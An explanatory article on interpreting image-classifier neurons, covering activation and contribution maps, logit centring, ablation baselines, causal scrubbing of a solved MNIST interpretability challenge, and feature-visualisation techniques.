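# Linking a vision neuron's visual pattern to the classes it supports

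## Neurons, activation maps and class scores

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as "tram" or "shark". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic are called weights, and training on large sets of labelled photographs sets them. The best-known training set is ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes. A network computes many intermediate numbers between the pixels and the answer, and the units that compute them are called neurons. Researchers can describe a neuron by the visual pattern that makes it produce a large number, such as fur or a wheel, or by the classes whose scores go up or down when it does. Explaining why a network labelled a photograph "tram" requires both descriptions and a way to link them.

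### From pixels to probabilities

A convolutional neural network, the classic design for images, works in stages called layers and takes as input three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. The first layer slides a small grid of weights over the image and, at each position, multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image resembles the grid of weights. A layer holds dozens or hundreds of such grids, and the next layer processes their results much as the first processed the pixels. *CNN Explainer* (2020), an interactive teaching tool, lets a beginner follow this arithmetic from a photograph of a coffee cup to the class "espresso".

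*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a layer's output as a cube of numbers. Two of its axes are positions in the image, and the third runs over the channels. A channel is one detector applied at every position. Each cell holds an activation, the number that the detector outputs at that position. A channel's slice of the cube is a flat grid called its activation map, which shows where in the image the detector fired and how strongly. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) instead uses "activation map" for the gradient of an activation with respect to the input. People use "neuron" for both a single cell and a whole channel, but the distinction matters little because every cell in a channel has the same weights and so responds to the same pattern.

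After multiplying and adding, most convolutional networks apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

At the end the network has one score per class, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

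p_c = exp(logit_c) / Σ_s exp(logit_s)

where the sum runs over all classes s. If every logit rises by the same amount, the top and bottom of the fraction grow by the same factor and no probability moves. Only the differences between logits matter, which has awkward consequences for anyone who reads a single logit by itself.

### What makes a neuron fire, and what its firing does

Neuroscientists call the stimulus that drives a neuron its receptive field. (Engineers often use the term more narrowly, for the patch of image that can influence the neuron at all.) In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a small network to work out the curvature of simple shaded surfaces. Its units developed receptive fields much like those of neurons in the visual cortex that most researchers took for edge or bar detectors. Nobody had linked such receptive fields with shading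 before, and someone who had recorded only what made the units fire would have classified them as edge detectors. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that a neuron's function also depends on its connections to later stages, which they named its projective field.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to image classifiers. It defines a unit's contribution as the combination of its receptive field (how the input drives the unit) and its projective field (how the unit drives the output), whereas an activation covers only the receptive field.

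Ranking detectors by activation alone can mislead, as a case in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) shows. Liu and colleagues gave a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog to ResNet-101, a 101-layer ImageNet classifier. A ball detector had the highest activation, ahead of a detector for dogs' heads. When they ranked the detectors by a combination of activation and effect on the prediction, the ball detector dropped out of the top five, and detectors for a dog's ears and head ranked highest. Another of the five responded to white stripes with black edges, which made no sense at first. Its measured effect on the class prompted them to load more sheepdog photographs, and they then noticed that the breed has a white strip between its dark eyes.

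To see a neuron's preferred pattern, researchers can collect the photographs that activate it most or compute an image that does so. Feature visualisation usually computes one. It starts from noise, calculates how each pixel should change to raise the activation, makes a small change and repeats, with extra constraints that keep the image legible. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pairs such an image with every activation, so that a list of channel numbers becomes a row of small pictures of floppy ears, snouts and fur. It also warns against replacing the pictures with words, because GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, has several floppy-ear detectors that appear to differ in the droopiness, length and surroundings of the ear. Even a good picture covers only the neuron's receptive field.

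### The last layer, where the sum is exact

In one common design, the effect of the final channels on the classes is simple enough to read straight off the weights. The network takes each channel's last activation map and averages it over all positions, a step called global average pooling. It then computes each logit as a weighted sum of those averages plus a constant. Write A_k(x,y) for the activation of channel k at position (x,y), N for the number of positions, w_ck for the weight from channel k to class c, and b_c for the constant, or bias. Then

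logit_c = b_c + Σ_k w_ck × (1/N) Σ_xy A_k(x,y)

There is nothing here but addition and multiplication by constants, so the weight can move inside the inner sum:

logit_c = b_c + Σ_k Σ_xy [ w_ck × A_k(x,y) / N ]

The term in brackets is what channel k adds to the logit for class c at one position. The terms for one channel form a contribution map over the grid, which is the activation map times a single number. Their sum is the channel's total contribution, w_ck times the mean of its activation map. For example, on a 7 × 7 grid (N = 49), a channel with activation 14 at seven positions and zero elsewhere has a mean of 2.0. If its weight to "boat" is 1.0, each of the seven positions adds 14/49, or about 0.29, to the boat logit, and the channel adds 2.0 in total.

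Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced this derivation as class activation mapping. They sum over positions instead of averaging, which rescales the map without changing the picture, and they set the bias to zero because it hardly affects classification. Their class activation map adds the maps of all channels together:

M_c(x,y) = Σ_k w_ck × A_k(x,y)

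On a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" was strong over the round upper part and the map for "palace" over the flat lower part. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the maps could locate objects, by drawing a box around the strongest region of each map and comparing it with boxes that people had drawn. For 43.0% of the ImageNet validation photographs, none of the best network's five guesses had both the class and the box right. Boxes from an older method, which traced gradients back to the pixels of GoogLeNet, failed on 50.6%. Training involved no boxes, so this is decent evidence that the maps track where the support for a class lies. However, each map sums over all channels, so it doesn't show which detector supplied that support, and a claim about one neuron needs that neuron's separate term.

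Later papers use the same algebra in other forms. *Cracking Instance Jigsaw Puzzles* (2025) writes the average explicitly and takes it over the tiles of a scanned microscope slide. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) treats the image's logit as the average of local logits, which come from applying the last layer at every position before pooling. It also reports that, in networks trained without labels, linear classifiers fitted only to the pooled averages still picked out foreground objects when applied at each position.

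### Earlier layers, where it is an approximation

For a channel further from the output, no single weight leads to the class. Its activation passes through more layers, and each ReLU on the way may pass the signal on or block it, depending on the rest of the image. The usual substitute for the weight is the gradient, the rate at which the logit would rise if the activation rose slightly:

contribution ≈ A_k(x,y) × ∂logit_c / ∂A_k(x,y)

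*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses this linear approximation in all its interfaces. Melander and colleagues call it ActGrad and find it prone to noise because it depends on the slope at a single point. They prefer integrated gradients, which average the slope along a path. With global average pooling and a linear last layer, the gradient is w_ck / N, and the formula gives the exact map.

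In a ReLU network, the logit exactly equals the sum of activation times gradient over one layer plus the sum of bias times gradient over all later layers, as explained in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020). The biases can matter a lot. On a photograph of a gazelle, ResNet-50 gave the correct class a logit of 18.3, but the activation terms alone summed to a negative number in many layers. After Grabska-Barwińska removed the biases and retrained the network, the activation terms in each layer summed to the new logit, 20.2.

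Even when the credits assigned to neurons and biases sum exactly to the logit, a neuron's credit can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose a logit equals ReLU(h − 3) and the activation h is 5. The logit is 2 and the gradient is 1, so the method credits h with 5 and the bias with −3. But setting h to zero lowers the logit by only 2, because the ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs.

Replacing an activation and running the network again is called ablation, and it directly tests any such credit. Cirillo and colleagues list three common replacements, which are zero, the neuron's average over a dataset, and its value on some other input. Using zero removes the neuron's output altogether, while using the average removes only what was unusual about it on this image. They demonstrate the third replacement on an image network that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. They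 inserted the output of one early module on a vacuum-cleaner recording into the run on a recording of rain, and the "vacuum cleaner" logit rose from 0.002 to 7.753.

### Signs and colours

Much of the confusion in reading these maps comes from negative values. An activation after a ReLU is never negative, so its map shows only where the pattern is present and how strongly. Weights and contributions can both be negative. When the ReLU output feeds into global average pooling and a linear last layer, a channel's contribution has the same sign as its weight. That weight is the same at every position, so the channel's contribution map never mixes positive and negative values.

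In earlier layers, a channel may have a negative weight onto a later neuron that lowers the class score, so the channel's firing raises that score. Melander and colleagues stress that the sign of a contribution reflects the net effect on the output, not the sign of any connection. The gradient also varies across the image, so a channel with positive activation in two corners of a photograph can raise the class score in one and lower it in the other.

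Colours add to the confusion because tools use them differently. AEVis, built by Liu and colleagues, shows negative activations in red and positive ones in green. Perturber, from *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021), shows high activations in red and negative ones in blue. (Negative activations appear when a tool records values before the ReLU, or when a network has no ReLU.) Grabska-Barwińska uses red for positive contributions and blue for negative ones. Without the caption, a reader can't tell whether a red patch means that a detector's output was below zero, that the detector fired strongly, or that the patch raised the class score.

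### Support is relative to the other classes

Even a contribution with the right sign can mislead. Suppose a network has only the classes boat, tram and shark, and their logits are equal before one channel's contribution is added. The channel has an activation of 2.0 and weights of 1.0, 1.5 and 0.9 to the three classes, so it adds 2.0, 3.0 and 1.8 to their logits.

| Class | Weight | Contribution | Probability before | Probability after | Centred contribution |
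|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.22 | −0.27 |
| Tram | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.33 | 0.60 | +0.73 |
| Shark | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.33 | 0.18 | −0.47 |

The channel raised the boat logit but cut the probability of a boat by a third, because it raised the tram logit more. Whether it supports "boat" therefore depends on which class "boat" is compared with. The channel favors boat over shark by 0.2, but tram over boat by 1.0.

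The network's behaviour doesn't determine the sign of the weight either. Subtracting 1.2 from all three weights makes them −0.2, 0.3 and −0.3. This leaves every probability on every image unchanged, but the contribution to "boat" goes from 2.0 to −0.4. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) analyses this problem for class activation maps, where such a shift can make highlighted regions vanish while the prediction stays the same.

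One remedy is to centre the contributions by subtracting their mean over all classes, here 2.27, from each one. The last column of the table shows the result, which a uniform shift of the weights does not change. *further comments*, a documentation page for software that analyses language models, describes applying the same correction once to the output weights. The other remedy is to take the logit difference between the class and a chosen rival. Boat minus tram is −1.0 before and after the shift. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends logit differences for language models for the same reason, since a well-chosen pair cancels out components that boost both answers.

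Centring also has a weakness, because the mean counts every class equally, including those that the rest of the network has already ruled out. Suppose the tram logit starts 5 below the other two. The same channel now raises boat's probability from 0.50 to 0.54, although boat's centred contribution is still −0.27. In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang (2022) instead subtract a weighted average of the contributions to the other classes from the contribution to the target class, with weights proportional to the other classes' current probabilities. For boat this gives −0.4 when the logits start equal and about +0.19 when tram starts 5 below, and both signs match the direction in which boat's probability moves. Wang and Wang prove that, for gradient methods, this is equivalent to explaining the probability instead of the logit, up to a constant factor.

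Their bird photographs show that the difference matters in practice. For a picture of a black-footed albatross, their classifier assigned a probability of 0.731 to northern fulmar and 0.221 to the albatross. They used Grad-CAM, a gradient-based relative of class activation mapping, to find the pixels that counted against the albatross, then blurred them. This should have raised the albatross's probability, but it fell below 0.05. When they used the weighted version of the map instead, the probability rose to 0.835.

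That example is a single image, but the general result has held up. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment on a set of bird photographs, keeping only the regions that counted in favour of the second-ranked class. That class's average share of the probability against the top class rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.759 with the weighted version. They could not reproduce the look of the published heatmaps. The negative areas were much larger in their versions, which is a reason not to judge such maps by eye.

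This matters in practice for ImageNet, because Sietzen and colleagues count ninety dog breeds among its classes. A fur detector that raised all ninety logits equally would help a model tell dogs from trams, but not a husky from a malamute.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns. The arithmetic so far has also been simplified by treating each channel as having only one. Cirillo and colleagues give the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network can encode more concepts than it has neurons if the concepts overlap. Suppose the channel in the table fired for both overhead wires and striped awnings. It would still have one weight to "tram", so at activation 2.0 it would add 3.0 to the tram logit whichever was in the photograph. If a feature visualisation happened to show only wires, the contribution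 would look sensible even on a picture of a shopfront. The activation map at least shows where the channel fired, so a person can check what is there.

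## A digit classifier explained from its neuron images

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, set a puzzle for people who try to explain neural networks from their internal workings. Casper invented a rule that sorts images of handwritten digits into two classes, trained a small convolutional network on the labels it produced, and published the network without the rule. Contestants had to recover the rule and explain how the network implemented it, and Casper could check their answers because he knew the rule. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the puzzle that spring, and Heimersheim, writing as StefanHex (2023), described the solution in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*. They got a central idea from pictures of individual neurons.

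Such checks are rare. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper complained that researchers in the field often pick networks and tasks that happen to suit their methods. When someone else sets the puzzle, researchers can't choose the network or the task.

### The puzzle

The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with bright ink on a dark background. Casper's rule put about half of them in class 0 and half in class 1. The class names are unrelated to the digits, so a picture of a "7" can belong to either class. Below, a number in quotation marks is always a digit. The network's answers matched the rule on 95.58% of test images. Casper also hinted that the rule could be stated in one sentence and that a particular image of a handwritten "1" might help.

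The network begins with two rounds of convolution, ReLU and pooling. Pooling shrinks the activation maps, leaving 400 numbers after the second round. The next layer has 200 neurons, each with a weight for each of the 400 numbers, and the last layer turns their activations into two logits. Each of the 200 neurons outputs one number for the whole image, so it has no activation map, and its contribution to a class is also a single number.

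### Working back from the logits

With only two classes, everything the network outputs depends on one logit difference, so there is no need to centre the logits. Writing a_k for the activation of neuron k, the difference is

logit_1 − logit_0 = (b_1 − b_0) + Σ_k (w_1k − w_0k) × a_k

Each term in the sum is one neuron's contribution to the logit difference between class 1 and class 0. The 200 weight differences also define a direction in the 200-dimensional space of neuron activations. Moving an image's activations in this direction raises the logit difference fastest.

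Heimersheim and Hobbhahn next used principal component analysis to see where the images fell in that space. This method finds the direction along which a cloud of points spreads most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. The first two directions covered about 90% of the variance, so a two-dimensional plot lost little information. The points formed a V, with class 0 images at its corner and class 1 images along its two arms. The logit-difference direction ran along the axis of the V, as expected if distance from the corner determines the class.

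There had to be two distinct ways for an image to belong to class 1, with class 0 in between. This was already a good part of the answer, and they got it without any neuron images, but the plot didn't show what the two ways were.

### Opposite pictures, same class

To find out, they used feature visualisation, which works for a direction as well as for a single neuron. They started with the directions that seemed most important, namely the logit difference, the two principal components and the two arms of the V. None gave a clear picture. The logit difference was probably unclear because two incompatible patterns both raise it, so the procedure has no single image to converge on. That doesn't explain why the separate arms were also unclear.

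Visualising all 200 neurons one at a time worked better. The images show positive pixel values in blue and negative ones in red. Many were blank or hard to read, but most of the legible ones showed the stroke of a "1", either in positive values with some stripes around it or in negative values.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then found that a few neurons dominated each arm of the V, and that these were the same neurons that had produced the legible pictures. Neurons showing a positive "1" pointed along the right arm, and those showing a negative "1" pointed along the left.

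They tested this reading by putting images through the network. The clue image landed further out along the right arm than any other image. The most extreme image on the left arm was a "0", which suggested nothing to them at the time. After looking at the pictures again, they inverted the clue image, replacing each pixel value c with 1 − c, and put this "anti-1" through the network. It lined up with the left arm. No image in the dataset looks like the anti-1, so they would have been unlikely to find it by browsing digits.

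Heimersheim and Hobbhahn multiplied each neuron's weight difference by its typical activation and found that every important neuron supports class 1. They considered this unusual, since one would expect a classifier to have some neurons for each class. This network outputs class 0 when neither type of neuron fires strongly. The weights were needed to discover this, because the images of the two types are negatives of each other and would naturally suggest that they support opposite classes.

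### The rule

Both groups seemed to measure how closely an image resembled something, so Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tried several measures of resemblance to find the right one. They checked whether each measure separated the two classes cleanly and whether it tracked an image's position along the first principal component. The second check was useful because it compared the measure with a quantity inside the network and could show that a measure was nearly right.

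The measure they settled on takes each pixel x_i of the image and the matching pixel c_i of the clue:

score = Σ_i x_i × (c_i − 0.5)

This is half the difference between the image's similarity to the "1", Σ x_i c_i, and its similarity to the anti-1, Σ x_i (1 − c_i). The recovered rule puts an image in class 0 if its score lies between −17,305 and −7,762, and in class 1 if its score lies outside that range. Of the 60,000 images, about 17,000 scored above this range, 14,000 below it and 29,000 inside it.

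Under this rule, ink on the clue's stroke raises the score, and ink anywhere else lowers it. MNIST files store pixel values from 0 to 255. If the clue's pixels run from 0 to 1, class 0 contains the images with more ink off the stroke than on it, by the equivalent of roughly 61 to 136 fully bright pixels. Images with a smaller excess are "similar to the 1", and images with a larger one are "similar to the anti-1". This also explains why a "0" appears at the end of the left arm, since a bold, round "0" has plenty of ink and hardly any of it falls where a "1" would be.

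Casper's actual rule used the L1 distance to the clue image, which is the sum of the absolute differences between matching pixels. Images at a small or large distance were in class 1, and those at a medium distance in class 0. The two rules look different but nearly coincide. Suppose every clue pixel is exactly 0 or 1 and the image uses the same scale. Then |x_i − c_i| equals x_i where the clue is dark and 1 − x_i where it is bright, and adding these up gives

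distance = Σ_i c_i − 2 × score

The first term is the same for every image, so a band of distances corresponds to a band of scores. The two rules differ only because of the grey pixels at the edges of the clue's stroke.

The recovered rule gave the same label as the network for 96.2% of images, which is about as high as one could expect. The network broke Casper's rule on 4.4% of test images, so even a perfect statement of the rule would match the network on only about 95.6% of them. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn attribute the remaining disagreement to the network's own mistakes, which is plausible, although they did not show it case by case.

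It is harder to judge how much the neuron pictures helped, because the hint was the same image used in the rule. Casper regretted publishing it because it let one person find the rule by playing with the network, without looking inside. Casper was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint, but nobody can test that now. Someone who has just been shown a handwritten "1" as a hint will also recognise a "1" in a blurry picture more readily. The anti-1 is better evidence that the pictures helped, since the hint didn't show it. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, later recovered the same kind of rule without the hint or any data, but only by training a different type of network whose weights are easier to read.

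Casper's companion puzzle suggests that the digit network may have been an easy one to explain. The puzzle used a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to sort pairs of numbers into two classes. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the transformer worked but argued that nobody could feasibly extract the rule from it. Casper thought it had learned to fill in labels from nearby examples and had no tidy internal procedure to find.

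### What to put in a neuron's place

The explanation so far was based on pictures, plots and weights. To test it, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn sorted the 200 neurons into 48 that detect the "1", 31 that detect the anti-1 and 121 "dead" ones that they believed did nothing. They then ablated the first two groups.

Their first attempt replaced the activations with zero, which would switch a neuron off if it output about zero whenever its special pattern was absent. But the anti-1 group's resting level was below zero, so zeroing it raised the logit difference on images where the group had been quiet and pushed almost every image into class 1.

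This can mislead badly. For example, suppose a neuron outputs −3 by default and 5 on the quarter of images that match its pattern. Its weight difference is 1, and the rest of the network adds 0.5 to the logit difference. If the total is positive, the network predicts class 1.

| Replacement | Value used | Logit difference, other image | Logit difference, matching image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 or 5 | −2.5 (class 0) | 5.5 (class 1) |
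| Zero | 0 | 0.5 (class 1) | 0.5 (class 1) |
| Mean | −1 | −0.5 (class 0) | −0.5 (class 0) |
| Minimum | −3 | −2.5 (class 0) | −2.5 (class 0) |

The neuron is crucial for the images that match its pattern and irrelevant to those that don't, but one would conclude the opposite from the zero row.

The negative resting level is a little strange because, according to StefanHex, the network has a ReLU between these 200 neurons and the logits. No value can be negative after a ReLU, and changing a negative value to zero before one would not affect the logits. Perhaps the network as run skips the ReLU. Either way, the experiment showed that zero was not a neutral value for this group.

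So they switched to each neuron's minimum over the dataset, which they took as its level when it detects nothing. Holding either group at its minimum lowered the logit difference, as expected if both groups support class 1. They also split the images into those closer to the "1" and those closer to the anti-1. On the anti-1 side, disabling the anti-1 group cut agreement with the network's original labels to about 50%, while disabling the "1" group changed almost nothing. On the "1" side, the results were reversed. Disabling both groups ruined performance on both sides. Agreement would be roughly 50% if every image were assigned to class 0, since 29,000 of the 60,000 images belong there.

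They chose this baseline only after zero had failed, and a researcher who keeps trying baselines can eventually find one that gives the expected answer. That is unlikely to explain this result because the experiment confirmed a specific prediction, that each group would matter for one set of images and not the other. The minimum also suits these neurons because they rest at the bottom of their range and fire upwards. For a neuron that rests in the middle and carries information in both directions, the minimum would be an extreme signal.

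The choice of replacement is also a problem in other networks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. One alternative it lists is optimal ablation, which uses the constant that harms the model's performance least. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites work by Miller and colleagues in which the measured quality of an explanation changed substantially with the ablation method.

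The mean isn't a safe default either. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), mean-ablating either of two different sets of components in a language model lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, so the test barely distinguished them. The researchers used zero ablation instead, and treated the results only as evidence of what happens when a component is missing.

### Causal scrubbing

Ablating a group of neurons can show that the group matters, but not that it carries the information a researcher thinks it does. The anti-1 neurons, for instance, might respond to several useful features of an image. For a stricter test, Heimersheim used causal scrubbing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists it as one of two popular ways to check a causal claim about a network.

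*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, introduced the method, which starts from a precise hypothesis about which parts of a network matter and what each of them represents. If the hypothesis is right, many activations should be interchangeable. For example, suppose a network takes three numbers as input, and a researcher thinks that one of its units represents only whether the first number is greater than 3. The unit's activations on (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) should then be interchangeable, because both inputs start with a number greater than 3. A unit that doesn't matter under the hypothesis should be able to take its activation from any input. The method makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all at once, and measures how well the network still performs.

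Swapping in a unit's activation from another input has an advantage over inserting a constant. Saying that a unit doesn't matter usually means that its activation carries no relevant information about the current input, not that the network would work just as well without the unit. A borrowed activation keeps a realistic value and the usual variation but is unrelated to the image being classified. If the anti-1 neurons had been irrelevant, borrowed values would have preserved their resting level and avoided the problem with zero.

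For the digit network, the hypothesis divided the images into three regions, above, inside and below the band of scores. Heimersheim replaced the activations as follows:

- A dead neuron received its activation on a random image.
- A "1" neuron should fire only above the band. If the current image was inside or below the band, the neuron received its activation on another image from those two regions. If the image was above the band, the replacement came from an image with a similar score.
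- An anti-1 neuron followed the same procedure, except that it should fire only below the band.

For a bold "0" with a score of −20,000, the anti-1 neurons would receive activations from images with scores close to −20,000, the "1" neurons from images with any score below −7,762, and the dead neurons from any image. The last layer would then classify a mix of activations from different digits. If the hypothesis is right, it should still output class 1.

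After all these swaps, 93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same. Heimersheim varied how similar the scores had to be, from within 0.01% to within 10%, and the figure dropped below 93% only when the tolerance exceeded 1%. Some tolerance was necessary because the original method permits swaps only between inputs with exactly the same value, and almost no two images have identical scores. Redwood Research lists this as a limitation of the method for any continuous quantity.

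That leaves about 6% of the network's behaviour that the hypothesis doesn't account for. Part of this probably comes from the rule and not from the sorting of neurons. The rule disagrees with the network on 3.8% of images. For these images, the permitted swaps mostly come from images that the network puts in the other class, so the network's label will often change even if every neuron is in the right group.

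Casper called the scrubbing the most compelling evidence in the solution, and its results compare well with those on other networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with very few connections to make them easier to explain, but their explanations still did not fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing. Redwood Research's own account of how a small network checks whether parentheses balance scored between 72% and 88%, with the lowest score for the most detailed version. The digit network's 93% to 94% must be adjusted before the comparison, because random guessing would preserve about half the labels. On a scale where guessing scores zero, it becomes 86% to 88%. The two scales still differ, because Redwood Research measured how well the network predicted the correct answers, while the digit network's figures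 measure how many of its labels stayed the same.

It isn't obvious what a good score is, either. A few months after the post came out, one of the developers of causal scrubbing wrote in its comments, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score like 95% would have seemed fine, but Redwood Research was getting scores low enough to suggest that its explanations were only partly right.

Heimersheim compared each label after the swaps with the one the network had originally given the same image, so any change counted against the hypothesis, even if it corrected a mistake. This avoids a problem with measuring average performance against the correct answers, where a false hypothesis can pass because the swaps fix some of the network's mistakes while introducing an equal number of new ones.

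Redwood Research acknowledges that a researcher can mistake a detector of one feature for a detector of another and still get a good result on the test if the two features are highly correlated in the dataset. In the digit network, an image's score falls as its ink away from the stroke increases, so the score must be closely related to the total amount of ink. If the "anti-1" neurons really responded to heavy ink in general, most of the permitted swaps would be the same and the result might hardly change. The visualisations are evidence against that interpretation because they show a gap in the shape of a "1", but they don't show how much the gap matters on real digits. The hypothesis also covers only the layer of 200 neurons and doesn't explain how the two convolutional layers before it turn pixels into a measure of similarity.

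## How an image of a neuron's preferred pattern is made

Neurons in the digit network were easy to picture because all its images showed a bright stroke on a dark background. Neurons in an ImageNet classifier are harder to picture because they may respond to fur, a wheel or something that has no name, and the photographs are full of backgrounds and other objects. Most newer methods combine real photographs with computed images, and they differ mainly in how far the result can depart from a real photograph.

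### Photographs that activate the neuron

To find the photographs that activate a neuron most, one runs a whole dataset through the network and sorts it by the neuron's activation. A channel's activation map also shows where the detector fired, so one can crop each photograph to that region. The results are real photographs, and they are varied. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) notes that one can also look at photographs that activate the neuron only moderately.

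Things occur together in photographs. If all the photographs that most strongly activate a neuron show dogs' heads on grass, the neuron may detect the head, the fur or the grass. Cropping removes the grass but can't separate the fur from the head, or a patch's texture from its colour.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, measured how much this matters. They studied features from sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's values as a few active features drawn from a large set. One feature's top photographs suggested pale tail feathers, but also fit a tail pose, a prominent tail or a bird in flight. They showed the AI model GPT-5.6-Terra the evidence for each of 1,000 features per dataset and asked which of two new photographs would activate the feature more. The two photographs were similar overall but activated the feature to very different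 degrees, and guessing would be right half the time.

For features of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, the top-activating photographs gave 66.3% accuracy on a dataset of bird species and 74.7% on ImageNet. Adding photographs with low activation raised accuracy to 73.0% and 76.9%. Top-activating photographs alone therefore leave much unclear about what a feature responds to, especially when the classes look alike, and also showing what fails to activate it is an easy improvement.

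A search also can't find a pattern that the dataset lacks, such as the anti-1 of the digit network.

### Following the gradient

The usual way to compute a picture is activation maximisation, which Erhan and colleagues proposed in 2009. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write it out as an algorithm. In its simplest form, it goes like this:

1. Fill an image x with random noise.
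2. Run the network and record the neuron's activation, a(x).
3. Compute the gradient ∂a/∂x, which gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the activation would rise if that value rose.
4. Change the image by a small step in that direction: x ← x + η × ∂a/∂x, where η sets the step size.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

Training a network uses the same kind of calculation, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. For a neuron in the first layer, the activation before the ReLU is a weighted sum of pixels, so the gradient is the neuron's grid of weights, and the image gradually turns into a copy of that grid. For a deeper neuron, the gradient depends on the current image. In that case, the procedure climbs to a nearby peak in activation, which may not be the highest one, and different starting noise can lead to different images.

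On an ImageNet network, this simple version produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron very strongly. Olah and colleagues say that nobody fully understands why, but they trace part of the noise to pooling and to convolutions that skip positions. Both pass more of the gradient to some pixels than to their neighbours, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and every step adds a little of that pattern to the image. Zhu and Cangelosi add that networks learn to use fine patterns that people can't recognise. The number of pixels also matters, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a tiny change to each can add up to a large change in activation. Adversarial examples, which are photographs that a network misclassifies after changes too small for a person to notice, probably result from the same weakness.

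The noise shows something the neuron responds to, but no photograph contains such a pattern, so the noise can't explain why the neuron fired on a photograph.

### Keeping the noise out

The oldest remedy is to subtract a penalty from a(x). The program then maximises a(x) − λR(x), where R measures an undesirable property of the image and λ sets the penalty's weight. A common choice for R is total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. Penalising it suppresses noise but also real edges, which are also large differences between neighbours. *SALVE* (2025) still uses total variation, along with a penalty on large pixel values and several random transformations, to picture the features of a sparse autoencoder.

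Random transformations suppress noise surprisingly well. At each step, the program slightly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before computing the gradient. Noise that activates the neuron only when every pixel is in exactly the right place loses its effect after a shift of a few pixels, whereas an eye or a patch of fur still activates it. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 and cropped the padding.

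They also changed how the program stores the image. Any image is a sum of waves, with slow waves for broad areas of light and dark and fast waves for fine detail. Photographs have most of their energy in the slow ones. In a Fourier parametrisation, the program adjusts the waves instead of the pixels. It stores a number z for each wave and multiplies it by a fixed factor w, larger for slow waves, to get the wave's strength, c = w × z. The gradient with respect to z is w times the gradient with respect to c, so one step of plain gradient ascent gives

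change in c = η × w² × ∂a/∂c

For the same gradient, a slow wave with w = 10 changes 100 times as much as a fast wave with w = 1. Olah and colleagues treated colour similarly, because red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs.

None of this changes which image has the highest activation, but it does change the program's route and therefore which peak it is likely to reach. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their images looked better because the program got further in the same time or because it reached different peaks.

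Even a clean picture shows just one version of what the neuron responds to. To get several, they optimised a batch of images together and penalised similarity between them. For each image they computed a table G, whose entry for channels i and j is Σ_xy A_i(x,y) × A_j(x,y), and added this term to the objective:

diversity = −Σ_a Σ_b≠a cos(G_a, G_b)

Here a and b run over the images in the batch, and cos is the cosine similarity of two tables. Because G sums over positions, moving a texture to another corner doesn't count as a difference.

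Generating a diverse set of images changed the interpretation of one GoogLeNet channel. The single image showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. The diverse set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, so the channel seemed to detect fur in general. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour happened to resemble dog fur. Another channel turned out to respond to cats, foxes and cars. However, the diversity term can also add unrelated things, such as stray eyes, because it pushes the images to differ.

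A stronger remedy is to generate the picture with a second network, trained to produce realistic images, and to optimise only that network's input. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studies brain regions, makes its images without optimising each one. Pictures made with a generator look the most like photographs, but it is hard to tell which parts come from the neuron and which from the generator.

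### Which number to maximise

The same procedure can maximise any number that the network computes, and the choice affects the picture.

| Objective | Quantity maximised | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | A_k(x,y) at one position | The pattern once, at that position |
| Channel | Σ_xy A_k(x,y) | The pattern repeated across the image |
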